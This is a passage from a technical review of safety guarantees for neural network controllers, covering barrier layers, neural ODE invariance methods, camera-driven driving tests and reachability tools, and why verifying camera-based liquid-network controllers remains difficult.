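If r is within the limits, the layer passes it on unchanged. If the network proposes 2 m/s² and the limit is 1.1, the layer returns 1.1. With several commands and safety rules, the layer has to solve a quadratic program, which standard software does in milliseconds.

The earlier layers also compute p from the current observation. When the limit is active, the output changes by b/1.8 per unit change in p, so ordinary training can adjust p through the layer. A fixed p often makes a vehicle too cautious, and training p can let the vehicle follow an expert's driving more closely. The proof allows any positive p that varies smoothly enough.

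Xiao and colleagues tested the layer in simulations of merging traffic and of robots avoiding obstacles. For the merging test, they trained ten models with the layer and ten without it. Some cars without the layer broke the 1.8-second rule. Cars with the layer kept to the rule when the expert they imitated left some margin, but could fall slightly below 1.8 seconds when the expert drove exactly at the limit. In a robot test, they trained with an obstacle with a 6-metre radius and then enlarged it. The robot with the layer still avoided the obstacle, but the one without the layer collided. In all these tests, the layer received exact positions and speeds.

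### Carrying the condition back into a neural ODE

*On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called invariance propagation, which changes the network's weights or inputs rather than correcting its output as a barrier layer does. The method starts from a requirement h(x) ≥ 0 on the state x of a neural ODE and applies to h the same barrier condition that the layer uses.

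Take a network with one state that follows dx/dt = θ·a, where θ is a weight in the last layer and a is the activity of the layer before. The requirement is that x stays at or below 1, so h = 1 − x, and the condition becomes

θ·a ≤ p·(1 − x)

With x = 0.9, a = 2 and p = 5, the right-hand side is 0.5, so θ can be at most 0.25. If training has set θ to 0.5, the method lowers it to 0.25 for this step and repeats the calculation at the next one. With many weights, a quadratic program finds the smallest change that meets the condition.

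Adjusting the last layer's weights is easy because the network's rate of change is linear in them. For deeper weights, the method treats each weight as a state and solves for its rate of change. Another term pulls the weights back towards their trained values. To alter the input instead of the weights, the method uses a network whose rate of change is linear in the input.

The results include a safety score for each task, which is negative if the output broke a requirement. They do not include violation rates.

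| Task | Score without the method | Score with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a spiral around two forbidden circles | −0.031 | 0.0002 to 0.003 |
| Predicting the motion of simulated robots within 34 joint limits | −1.78 | 0.0 |
| Overtaking a car with noisy lidar, 100 test cases | −17.26 | 1.83 |

In the overtaking task, a simulated car starts at 18 m/s behind one driving at 13.5 m/s. Its network receives 100 distance readings from a lidar, a laser sensor, and the method changes these readings just enough to make the resulting command safe. BarrierNet scored 7.69, and a barrier filter with fixed parameters scored 24.60. These higher scores mean that the car kept farther away than necessary, which Xiao and colleagues count as a drawback. However, the noise affected only the network's input. The calculation took both cars' positions from other sources, such as GPS, which the researchers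 assumed to be available.

The networks described in these experiments were ordinary fully connected networks, not LTCs or CfCs. They computed the rate of change and had three layers in the first two tasks and five in the driving task. The method could probably work for an LTC, whose rate of change is linear in the constants A, although changing A has no effect when f is zero. A CfC has no differential equation, so the theorems do not apply to it.

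### Camera-driven tests

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) combined a barrier layer with camera input in *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Convolutional layers and an LSTM estimate the car's position in its lane, its heading, the distance to an obstacle and the obstacle's sideways position. The barrier layer uses these estimates to limit acceleration and steering rate. It treats the obstacle as a disk that the car's centre must not enter. They trained the system on about 400,000 images that the VISTA simulator generated from two hours of real driving. A controller with access to the true positions supplied the correct commands for training.

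Xiao, Wang and Rus later ran another obstacle test in VISTA for *ABNet* (2024), which averages the commands of several barrier layers. If each command meets a linear limit, their average does too, so the guarantee still holds.

| Study | Controller | Crashes | Passed the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No barrier layer | 53% | Not reported |
| 2022 | Barrier layer, positions estimated from the camera | 28% | Not reported |
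| 2022 | Barrier layer, true obstacle positions | 3% | Not reported |
| 2024 | No barrier layer | 6% | 94% |
| 2024 | BarrierNet | 3% | 33% |
| 2024 | ABNet | 0% | 100% |

In the 2022 study, the barrier layer halved the crash rate, but more than a quarter of the runs still ended in a crash. Most of these crashes disappeared when the layer received the true positions instead of camera-based estimates, so the estimates were the main cause. In the 2024 study, BarrierNet cars often braked and stopped in front of the obstacle instead of steering round it. They still crashed in 3 per cent of runs, although the same results list BarrierNet as having a theoretical guarantee. ABNet's record is much better, but if it came from 100 runs, it would still be compatible with a true crash rate of up to 3 per cent.

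The 2022 team also tested its system on a full-size car, a 2019 Lexus, which steered from camera images alone at a snow-covered rural site. For safety, nearly all the obstacles were virtual, drawn into the camera images using the car's GPS position. A few runs used a real parked car. With the barrier, the car stayed on the road better in two sharp turns and left more room around the obstacle in two obstacle tests than it did without the barrier. This comparison was qualitative, and the team reports no crash rate for the full-size car.

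In *Learning Stability Attention in Vision-based End-to-end Driving Policies*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) tested a related design in a simulator and on a full-size car. The design uses control Lyapunov functions to bring the car back towards a target path, whereas a barrier only keeps it out of the unsafe set.

### Enough braking power and a solvable problem

The barrier layer's safety guarantee holds only if its optimisation problem has a solution at every step. In the example, a car travelling at 20 m/s approaches a stationary obstacle under the 1.8-second rule, while the network's proposed command is always to hold that speed. The table shows when the layer starts to brake and how hard it must brake to stay exactly at its limit.

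| p (per second) | Gap when braking starts | Hardest braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76 m | 3.9 m/s² |
| 2 | 46 m | 6.8 m/s² |
| 5 | 40 m | 8.4 m/s² |

A car on a dry road can brake at about 8 m/s², so with p = 5 the barrier condition requires harder braking than the car can achieve, and the optimisation problem has no solution. On snow, where the limit may be 2 or 3 m/s², it has no solution for any of the three values of p. The theorem in *BarrierNet* assumes only that p varies smoothly enough, but it also needs the assumption that a solution always exists.

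A designer can choose a barrier that accounts for the car's braking limit. If a is the strongest possible braking, the stopping distance is v²/(2·a), and b = z − v²/(2·a) works for a stationary obstacle. Full braking makes db/dt equal 0, so the car always has a command that meets the condition. Finding such a function is much harder when steering, several obstacles or a road edge are involved.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the safety conditions can conflict with the control limits. They train on commands that satisfy both, removing the control limits during training and restoring them afterwards. They note that the optimisation problem may still have no solution for inputs the network has never seen, and suggest another barrier to keep the car in states where a solution exists. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, build the limit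 into the network, so the controller doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem as it runs. But they start from "a valid CBF", a control barrier function that already respects the plant's limits.

### A model that matches the road

The calculation needs the plant's equations to predict how b will change. The stopping distance from 20 m/s is 25 metres with a = 8 m/s², but 100 metres with a = 2 m/s². A car that assumed dry asphalt and started braking 25 metres from an obstacle on snow would hit it at about 17 m/s.

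The equations in the 2022 driving study describe a car whose tyres do not slip sideways. On the snowy test site the tyres did slip, and in one test the Lexus was slow to return to the road even with its steering wheel at the limit. When the equations of the controlled system are unknown, Xiao, Wang and Rus suggest learning them with a neural ODE, but the guarantee would then hold only for the learned equations.

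The condition must also hold between the computer's updates. When the limit is active, b can shrink by a fraction of about p·Δt during an interval Δt. With 30 updates per second, a p above 30 could therefore take b below 0 before the next update. Xiao, Wang and Rus attribute BarrierNet's simulated crashes to badly learned parameters that made this problem serious. The designers of BarrierNet suggest updating the command whenever the state has changed enough, instead of at fixed times.

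### An uncertain estimate of the gap

In the first example, suppose the true gap is 45 metres but the camera system estimates 50. The layer then allows the car to accelerate at 1.1 m/s², although the correct limit requires it to brake at 0.3 m/s². If the estimated gap is never more than 5 metres too large and the speeds are correct, the car can end up at most 5 metres closer than the rule allows. The designer can prevent this by subtracting 5 metres from every estimate, which makes the car follow at a greater distance.

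Errors in speed matter too. If the system overestimates the speed of the car in front by 2 m/s, b can fall to −2/p, which is −4 metres when p is 0.5. So the value of p that allows gentle braking also makes the car more sensitive to this error.

Measurement-robust barrier functions apply the same idea to plants with many states, by requiring the condition to hold for every estimation error within a known bound. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a version that protects the original safe set when the errors are small. When they are larger, the car may leave that set, but only up to a limit that depends on the error. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) adapts such barriers while the vehicle is moving. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) uses learning for the same problem, and *Output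 Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) handles both estimation error and limits on the commands.

For a camera, the error bound is hard to find. In the 2022 driving study, crashes rose most sharply with errors in the obstacle's sideways position, which determines whether the car should pass on the left or the right. Subtracting a few metres from the gap does not correct a car that steers towards the wrong side. Xiao and colleagues left calibrating this uncertainty to future work. Two years later, Xiao, Wang and Rus still listed the need for an accurate state as a limitation, and proposed exploring foundation models, large networks pre-trained on broad data, to estimate the state.

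## Do the results reach a camera-driven car or drone?

In the 2022 driving study, most of the barrier layer's crashes disappeared when it received true positions instead of estimates from the camera. The reachtubes for the LTC cart-pole also depend on true positions, because that controller reads the state of the cart and pole directly. Researchers promoted liquid networks for cars and drones that steer by camera, and in the car nearly all the trained parameters lie between the image and the liquid neurons.

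### Counting the parameters

According to IST Austria, the complete driving system has 75,000 trainable parameters. The share of the control neurons follows from the neuron model. In the designers' published code, each connection has four trained numbers: a weight, the steepness and midpoint of its sigmoid, and a target level. Each neuron has three more: a capacitance, a leak and a resting level. If the driving network used the same set, its 253 synapses and 19 neurons have

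253 × 4 + 19 × 3 = 1,069

parameters, which is 1.4 per cent of the total. The perception layers hold the other 74,000 or so. The drone networks also pass each image through convolutional layers first. The later CfC controllers that learned to fly in simulation had 34 liquid neurons behind those layers.

| | LTC cart-pole | Lane-keeping car |
|---|---|---|
| What the controller reads | Four exact numbers | 32 features computed from each camera image |
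| Liquid neurons | 8 | 19 |
| Trained parameters before the liquid neurons | None | About 74,000 |
| Time span | 10 seconds | About 2 minutes for one trip on the test road |
| Evidence | Statistical reachtube, no unsafe set | Test drives |

The parameter count does not measure how hard each part is to verify. Convolutional layers have no memory, and existing verifiers can bound the outputs of small networks that contain them if someone specifies the set of input images. Specifying that set is the main obstacle for a camera-driven vehicle.

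### Why a property over images is hard to state

For the cart-pole, the starting set is a short list of limits, such as a lean between two angles and a speed between two values. A colour image of 200 × 360 pixels is a list of 216,000 numbers. To prove a property such as "whenever the car is a metre to the right of the lane centre, the network steers left", an engineer would have to cover every image the camera could take from there, in any light and on any road surface. No formula defines which lists of 216,000 numbers are such images.

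Verifiers usually avoid this problem by starting from one recorded image and letting every pixel vary slightly. *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) reports such a test on two classifiers of handwritten digits, which combine two convolutional layers with a linear neural ODE. Each pixel could change by up to half a grey level out of 255. An older tool, NNV 2.0, proved that the answer stayed the same for 49 of 50 images on the smaller network and all 50 on the larger one, taking 11 and 166 seconds per image. The newer tool, TNODEV, took about 2 seconds and 1 second, but proved this for only 29 and 30 images. When each pixel could change by up to a full grey level, TNODEV proved it for one image in 50.

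A change of half a grey level is invisible, but if a car moves ten centimetres sideways, the edge of a white lane marking shifts by several pixels, and some of those pixels may change by more than 100 grey levels. A proof about one image and its close neighbours therefore doesn't cover the image the camera takes a moment later. Verifying a closed loop requires a proof that covers the whole sequence of images.

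Some changes to an image can be described with only one or two numbers. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) certified a digit classifier against changes in brightness and contrast. This is closer to what happens on a road, where clouds change the brightness of the whole image. But moving within the lane changes more than brightness and contrast, so the verifier also needs a model that links the image to the vehicle's position.

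### A generative model in place of the camera

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, used such a model for an aircraft that taxis along a runway by camera. The plant has two states, the distance p from the centre line in metres and the heading error θ in degrees. The aircraft moves at v = 5 m/s, and its front and back wheels are L = 5 metres apart:

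dp/dt = v·sin θ

dθ/dt = (v/L)·tan φ

A neural network estimates p and θ from a camera on the right wing, and a simple rule turns the estimates into a steering angle, φ = −0.74·p − 0.44·θ.

The researchers replaced the camera with a conditional generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images for a given description. Here the description is p and θ, plus two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent variation in the surroundings. Connecting the image generator to the controller gives one network that takes these four numbers and outputs a steering angle. The image is an intermediate result inside this network, so a verifier only needs ranges for the four inputs. Katz and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022, with a controller that updated its command once a second.

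This method requires large simplifications. The team reduced each colour image of 200 × 360 pixels to a grey image of 8 × 16 pixels, from 216,000 values to 128. They also replaced the original image generator with a smaller network trained to imitate it. The combined network has seven layers with ReLU activations. A proof about this network covers only the images that the small generator can produce, and whether those include everything the real camera would see has to be tested empirically.

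ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues divided the range of each state into 128 parts, which gives 16,384 cells. For each cell, their method works as follows:

1. Simulate random trajectories from the cell for one time step, and draw a region around their start and end points with some extra room.
2. Fit a linear formula for the steering angle in that region, with an error margin that covers the largest difference from the network's output.
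3. Use the reachability tool CORA to compute where the aircraft can go if it follows the linear formula plus any error within the margin.
4. Check that the aircraft stays inside the region during the step. If it doesn't, enlarge the region and repeat.
5. Record which cells the aircraft can reach from this one.

The records form a graph of cells. Tracing the graph backwards from the states off the runway shows which cells could lead there. All other cells are safe indefinitely. The method lets the steering respond at every instant, while earlier methods assumed a fixed number of updates per second. The table shows the share of the state space from which the aircraft provably stays on the runway, if the linear formulas and their margins are correct.

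| Steering updates | Share of cells proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 per second | 90% |
| 2 per second | 89% |
| 10 per second | 76% |
| 100 per second | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |
| Continuous, with error margins enlarged by 10% | 83% |

Faster updates normally improve control, so the drop to zero is a fault of the method. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues attribute it to an error that accumulates at every step. Suppose the 128 position cells cover 20 metres, so each is 16 centimetres wide. At a heading error of 5 degrees, the aircraft drifts sideways by 4 millimetres in a hundredth of a second. If it starts near the edge of a cell, this drift takes it into the next cell, and the method counts all of that cell as reachable. Repeating this 100 times a second lets the modelled aircraft move sideways at 16 m/s instead of 0.44 m/s. The camera on the car in the CfC test ran at 30 frames per second, between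 the 10 updates per second that gave 76 per cent and the 100 that gave zero.

The results for continuous steering have a more serious gap. The researchers set the error margins by comparing the network with the linear formula, then used two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, to try to prove that the margins hold throughout each cell. For about 80 per cent of the cells, the verifiers could neither prove nor disprove this. Most of these α,β-CROWN queries ran out of time, even with a limit of 12 hours, and most of the nnenum runs stopped with an error. One likely reason is that the margin is a condition on the network's output relative to a function of its input, while the tools take conditions on the output alone. A few of the remaining cells had counterexamples about 5 per cent outside the margin, so the researchers enlarged the margins.

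The 83 per cent is therefore the share of cells that would be safe if all the margins held, but the verifiers confirmed the margins for at most about a fifth of the cells. Confirming a cell's margin is also not enough to show that the cell is safe, because the verdict relies on the margins of the other cells the aircraft passes through.

A liquid controller would make the grid much larger, because its neurons have states of their own. The taxiing controller has no memory, so its grid needs only two dimensions. Adding 19 neurons, with each neuron's range divided only in half, would increase the number of cells from 16,384 to 8.6 billion. An analyst would need to enclose the neurons' states in some other way, such as with a reachtube.

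### An error bound in place of the camera

A simpler option is to assume that the camera system's estimates are never wrong by more than a known amount, as the measurement-robust barrier functions do. The taxiing aircraft shows what such a bound provides. For small angles, its equations reduce to

d²p/dt² = −0.0646·p − 0.44·dp/dt + 0.0873·w

where w is the error in the steering angle, in degrees, that results from the wrong estimates. This is the equation of a damped spring pushed by w. A constant error of one degree moves the aircraft 1/0.74 = 1.35 metres off the centre line. The spring hardly overshoots, so an error that varies in the worst possible way within one degree moves it at most 1.36 metres.

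If the error in estimated position is at most 1 metre and the error in estimated heading is at most 2 degrees, w is at most 0.74 × 1 + 0.44 × 2 = 1.62 degrees. An aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead then stays within 2.2 metres of it indefinitely. This calculation doesn't involve pixels or a neural network, and a reachability tool could repeat it for the exact equations.

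The 1 metre and 2 degree error bounds are hard to justify because they must hold for every image the camera could produce. Measurements on recorded flights give errors only for the recorded images. Low sun on a wet runway could produce a larger error, and the proof no longer holds if an error exceeds the bounds.

The bound is also harder to state for the liquid driving network. The taxiing network outputs a position and a heading, which an engineer can compare with a survey or GPS, but the 32 features that feed the liquid neurons have no units and no true values. An analyst could instead bound the difference between the network's steering and that of a simple rule that uses the true position. In the taxiing example, each degree of difference would add at most 1.36 metres of position error. However, the liquid network's steering also depends on its neurons' states, so the bound would have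 to hold for every image and every earlier sequence of images.

### What current tools can handle

The reachability tools available in 2022 could already do more than the comparison in the LRT-NG paper suggests. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the tool NNVODE and tested it on the cart-pole from the LRT-NG paper, apparently in its CT-RNN version, with the same starting radius of 0.0001. NNVODE took 68 seconds to cover 0.1 seconds of motion, 404 seconds to cover one second and 835 seconds to cover two. JuliaReach, which the LRT-NG team had not included, covered two seconds in 36 seconds. Flow\* did not finish within the two-hour limit.

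GoTube took 3,066 seconds for the two-second run. In most of the tests it produced the widest sets of the four tools, which conflicts with its developers' results. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tried only three to five settings per benchmark and say they are not experts on every tool, so their comparison may underrate some tools. They list the growth in computing time with the number of states among their main challenges. In another of their tests, adding two states to a small oscillator model raised the fastest method's running time from 34 to 441 seconds, and three other methods timed out.

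TNODEV, from June 2026, is the first of these tools to check the CT-RNN cart-pole against a safe set. It first simulates some starting states to look for a violation. If it finds none, it encloses the final states in a box by simulating a system with twice as many variables, where half of the variables track the lower limits and half the upper limits. If this box extends beyond the safe set, TNODEV splits the starting set in half and tries again.

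For the 12-state cart-pole, the safe set requires the pole to lean between −0.9 and 1.1 degrees and the cart to be within 1.5 centimetres of the centre, which is much stricter than the simulator's failure limits. TNODEV proved the property in 56 seconds by splitting the starting set into 32 pieces. It chose which variable's range to halve by multiplying the width of each range by the equations' sensitivity to that variable. When it halved the widest range instead, it needed 1,019 pieces and almost three minutes.

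The proof covers only the state at the final time, so the pole could leave the safe set earlier and return. Sayed and colleagues do not give the final time for this benchmark. They describe the tool as sound, but it computes each box with an ordinary numerical solver, and they do not mention accounting for the solver's error.

The benchmark closest to driving in the same paper is a car that follows another. The two cars have eight states in total. The controller is a memoryless network with five layers of 20 neurons, and it updates every 0.1 seconds. The car in front brakes at 2 m/s², and for five seconds the car behind must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. TNODEV proved this in under three minutes when the cars' equations were linear and in 20 minutes when they contained tanh functions. The controller works from numerical states instead of images.

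*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses a GPU to handle many more states. Its tool, DiffReach, describes each set by a linear formula plus an interval for the error, so the calculation consists of matrix operations of fixed size. DiffReach can also represent a controller that holds its command constant between updates, as a vehicle's computer does. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 states in total, it computed the reachable sets over two seconds of flight in 0.2 seconds. In the position variables, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated flights.

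Longer time spans remain difficult. When Shen and Chou extended the runs of a quadrotor with a neural controller to five times their usual length, the computed reachable sets became infinitely large in 42 per cent of cases. Splitting the range of the drone's three tilt angles reduced this to 24 per cent. They also trained controllers with a penalty on the size of the reachable set, which made the sets much tighter but slightly reduced performance. A similar penalty might help with an LTC or CfC, which nobody in this group has tried to verify.

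| Tool | System | States | Time span | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNVODE (Manzanas Lopez and colleagues) | Cart-pole with a neural controller | 12 | 2 s | 835 s |
| TNODEV (Sayed and colleagues) | Cart-pole with 8 CT-RNN neurons | 12 | Not stated | 56 s |
| TNODEV (Sayed and colleagues) | Car-following, linear equations | 8 | 5 s | 163 s |
| TNODEV (Sayed and colleagues) | Car-following, tanh equations | 8 | 5 s | 1,202 s |
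| DiffReach (Shen and Chou) | Six coupled quadrotors | 72 | 2 s | 0.2 s |
| DiffReach (Shen and Chou) | Arm with ten joints | 40 | 1 s | 0.05 s |

The run times come from different computers, and the systems differ in difficulty, so the table does not rank the tools.

The work of Xie and Alanwar bears most directly on liquid neurons because it deals with sigmoid gates. Most reachability tools approximate a gate by a Taylor polynomial around the middle of the current range. The denominator of the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is zero at the imaginary number iπ, so a Taylor polynomial centred on 0 is accurate only for x between −π and π, however many terms it has. On the range from −4 to 4, a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 is wrong by up to 3.46, although the sigmoid always lies between 0 and 1. Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the whole range instead of one point, are wrong by at most 0.00044 at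 the same degree.

For a gate with steepness s, the limit shrinks from π to π/s. The designers' LTC code starts training with a typical steepness of 5.5, so the limit is 0.57. The states of such neurons can easily vary more than that during ordinary driving. In the cart-pole tests, the starting radius was 0.0001, so this limit would matter only after the tube had grown a great deal.

One of Xie and Alanwar's test systems is an oscillator in which a sigmoid of the position multiplies the speed, much as an LTC's gates multiply the neuron's state. From the same starting set, the method lost its enclosure by the 22nd step with Taylor polynomials but completed all 100 steps with Chebyshev polynomials. However, switching to Chebyshev polynomials enlarged the largest starting set that the method could handle by only 9 to 16 per cent. The oscillator has just two state variables, and the proofs cover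 its step-by-step approximation, not the differential equation.

None of these four projects' benchmarks include an LTC or a CfC. The omission is noticeable for TNODEV because Sayed and colleagues cite the paper on the 19-neuron driving controller as an example of why neural ODEs need verification, and the source of their CT-RNN cart-pole also has an LTC version. Lechner's thesis on verification also leaves out the driving controller he co-designed.

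### The case for verifying only the control neurons

The network's small size would help most if an analyst could ignore the camera. If the last perception layer ended in a bounded function such as tanh, each of its 32 features would stay within a fixed range for any image. The analyst could then treat the features as 32 unknown inputs that vary freely within their ranges, and compute a reachtube for the car and the 19 neurons.

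With four states for the car, this tube would have 23 dimensions. With an LSTM controller of 64 cells, it would have 132, because each cell has an output and a memory value. A calculation with 23 dimensions is at least conceivable, since DiffReach has handled 72 states, though without liquid gates. As long as the features stayed in their ranges, the proof would hold for all images, and the team could retrain the perception layers or change the camera without repeating it.

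The argument fails because the analysis no longer links the features to the car's position through the camera. A useful controller must steer left when the car is too far to the right, so some feature values within the ranges make it steer left. If the features can vary freely, they can keep those values while the car drifts off the left side of the road. The reachtube must include this run, so no analysis of this kind can prove that the car stays in its lane, however small the controller is.

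For example, suppose the taxiing aircraft's position estimate can take any value between −10 and 10 metres, regardless of where the aircraft is. An estimate stuck at −10 gives an initial steering angle of 7.4 degrees. The angle shrinks as the aircraft turns, because the steering rule also responds to the heading, but an aircraft that starts on the centre line pointing straight ahead still drifts 10 metres to the side in about 9 seconds. If the estimates are instead within 1 metre of the true position and 2 degrees of the true heading, the same steering rule keeps the aircraft within 2.2 metres of the centre line.

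The ranges also allow combinations of features that no image produces. For example, one feature might grow as the left lane marking gets closer, and another as the right one does. The two markings cannot both be close on a road of constant width, but the ranges allow both features to be large at once. Training did not include this combination, so the network may respond to it in any way. Narrowing the ranges to the values seen on recorded drives rules out some of these combinations, but an unfamiliar road can then produce features outside the ranges, which the proof does not cover.

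Letting the inputs take any value in a range is still useful for analysing short periods. If dazzling light ruins the aircraft's position estimate for half a second, the worst estimate between −10 and 10 metres moves an aircraft on the centre line by at most about 8 centimetres and turns it by at most 3.3 degrees. An analyst could compute the same kind of limit for the 19 neurons and the car, and it would hold for any camera images during that half second. To show that the car recovers afterwards, the analyst has to model how its movement changes the camera images.

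Reconnecting it requires a separate range of feature values for each position and heading of the car. Those ranges depend on what the camera sees from each position, so computing them requires a generative model or an error bound, as well as an analysis of the 74,000 parameters that turn the image into features.
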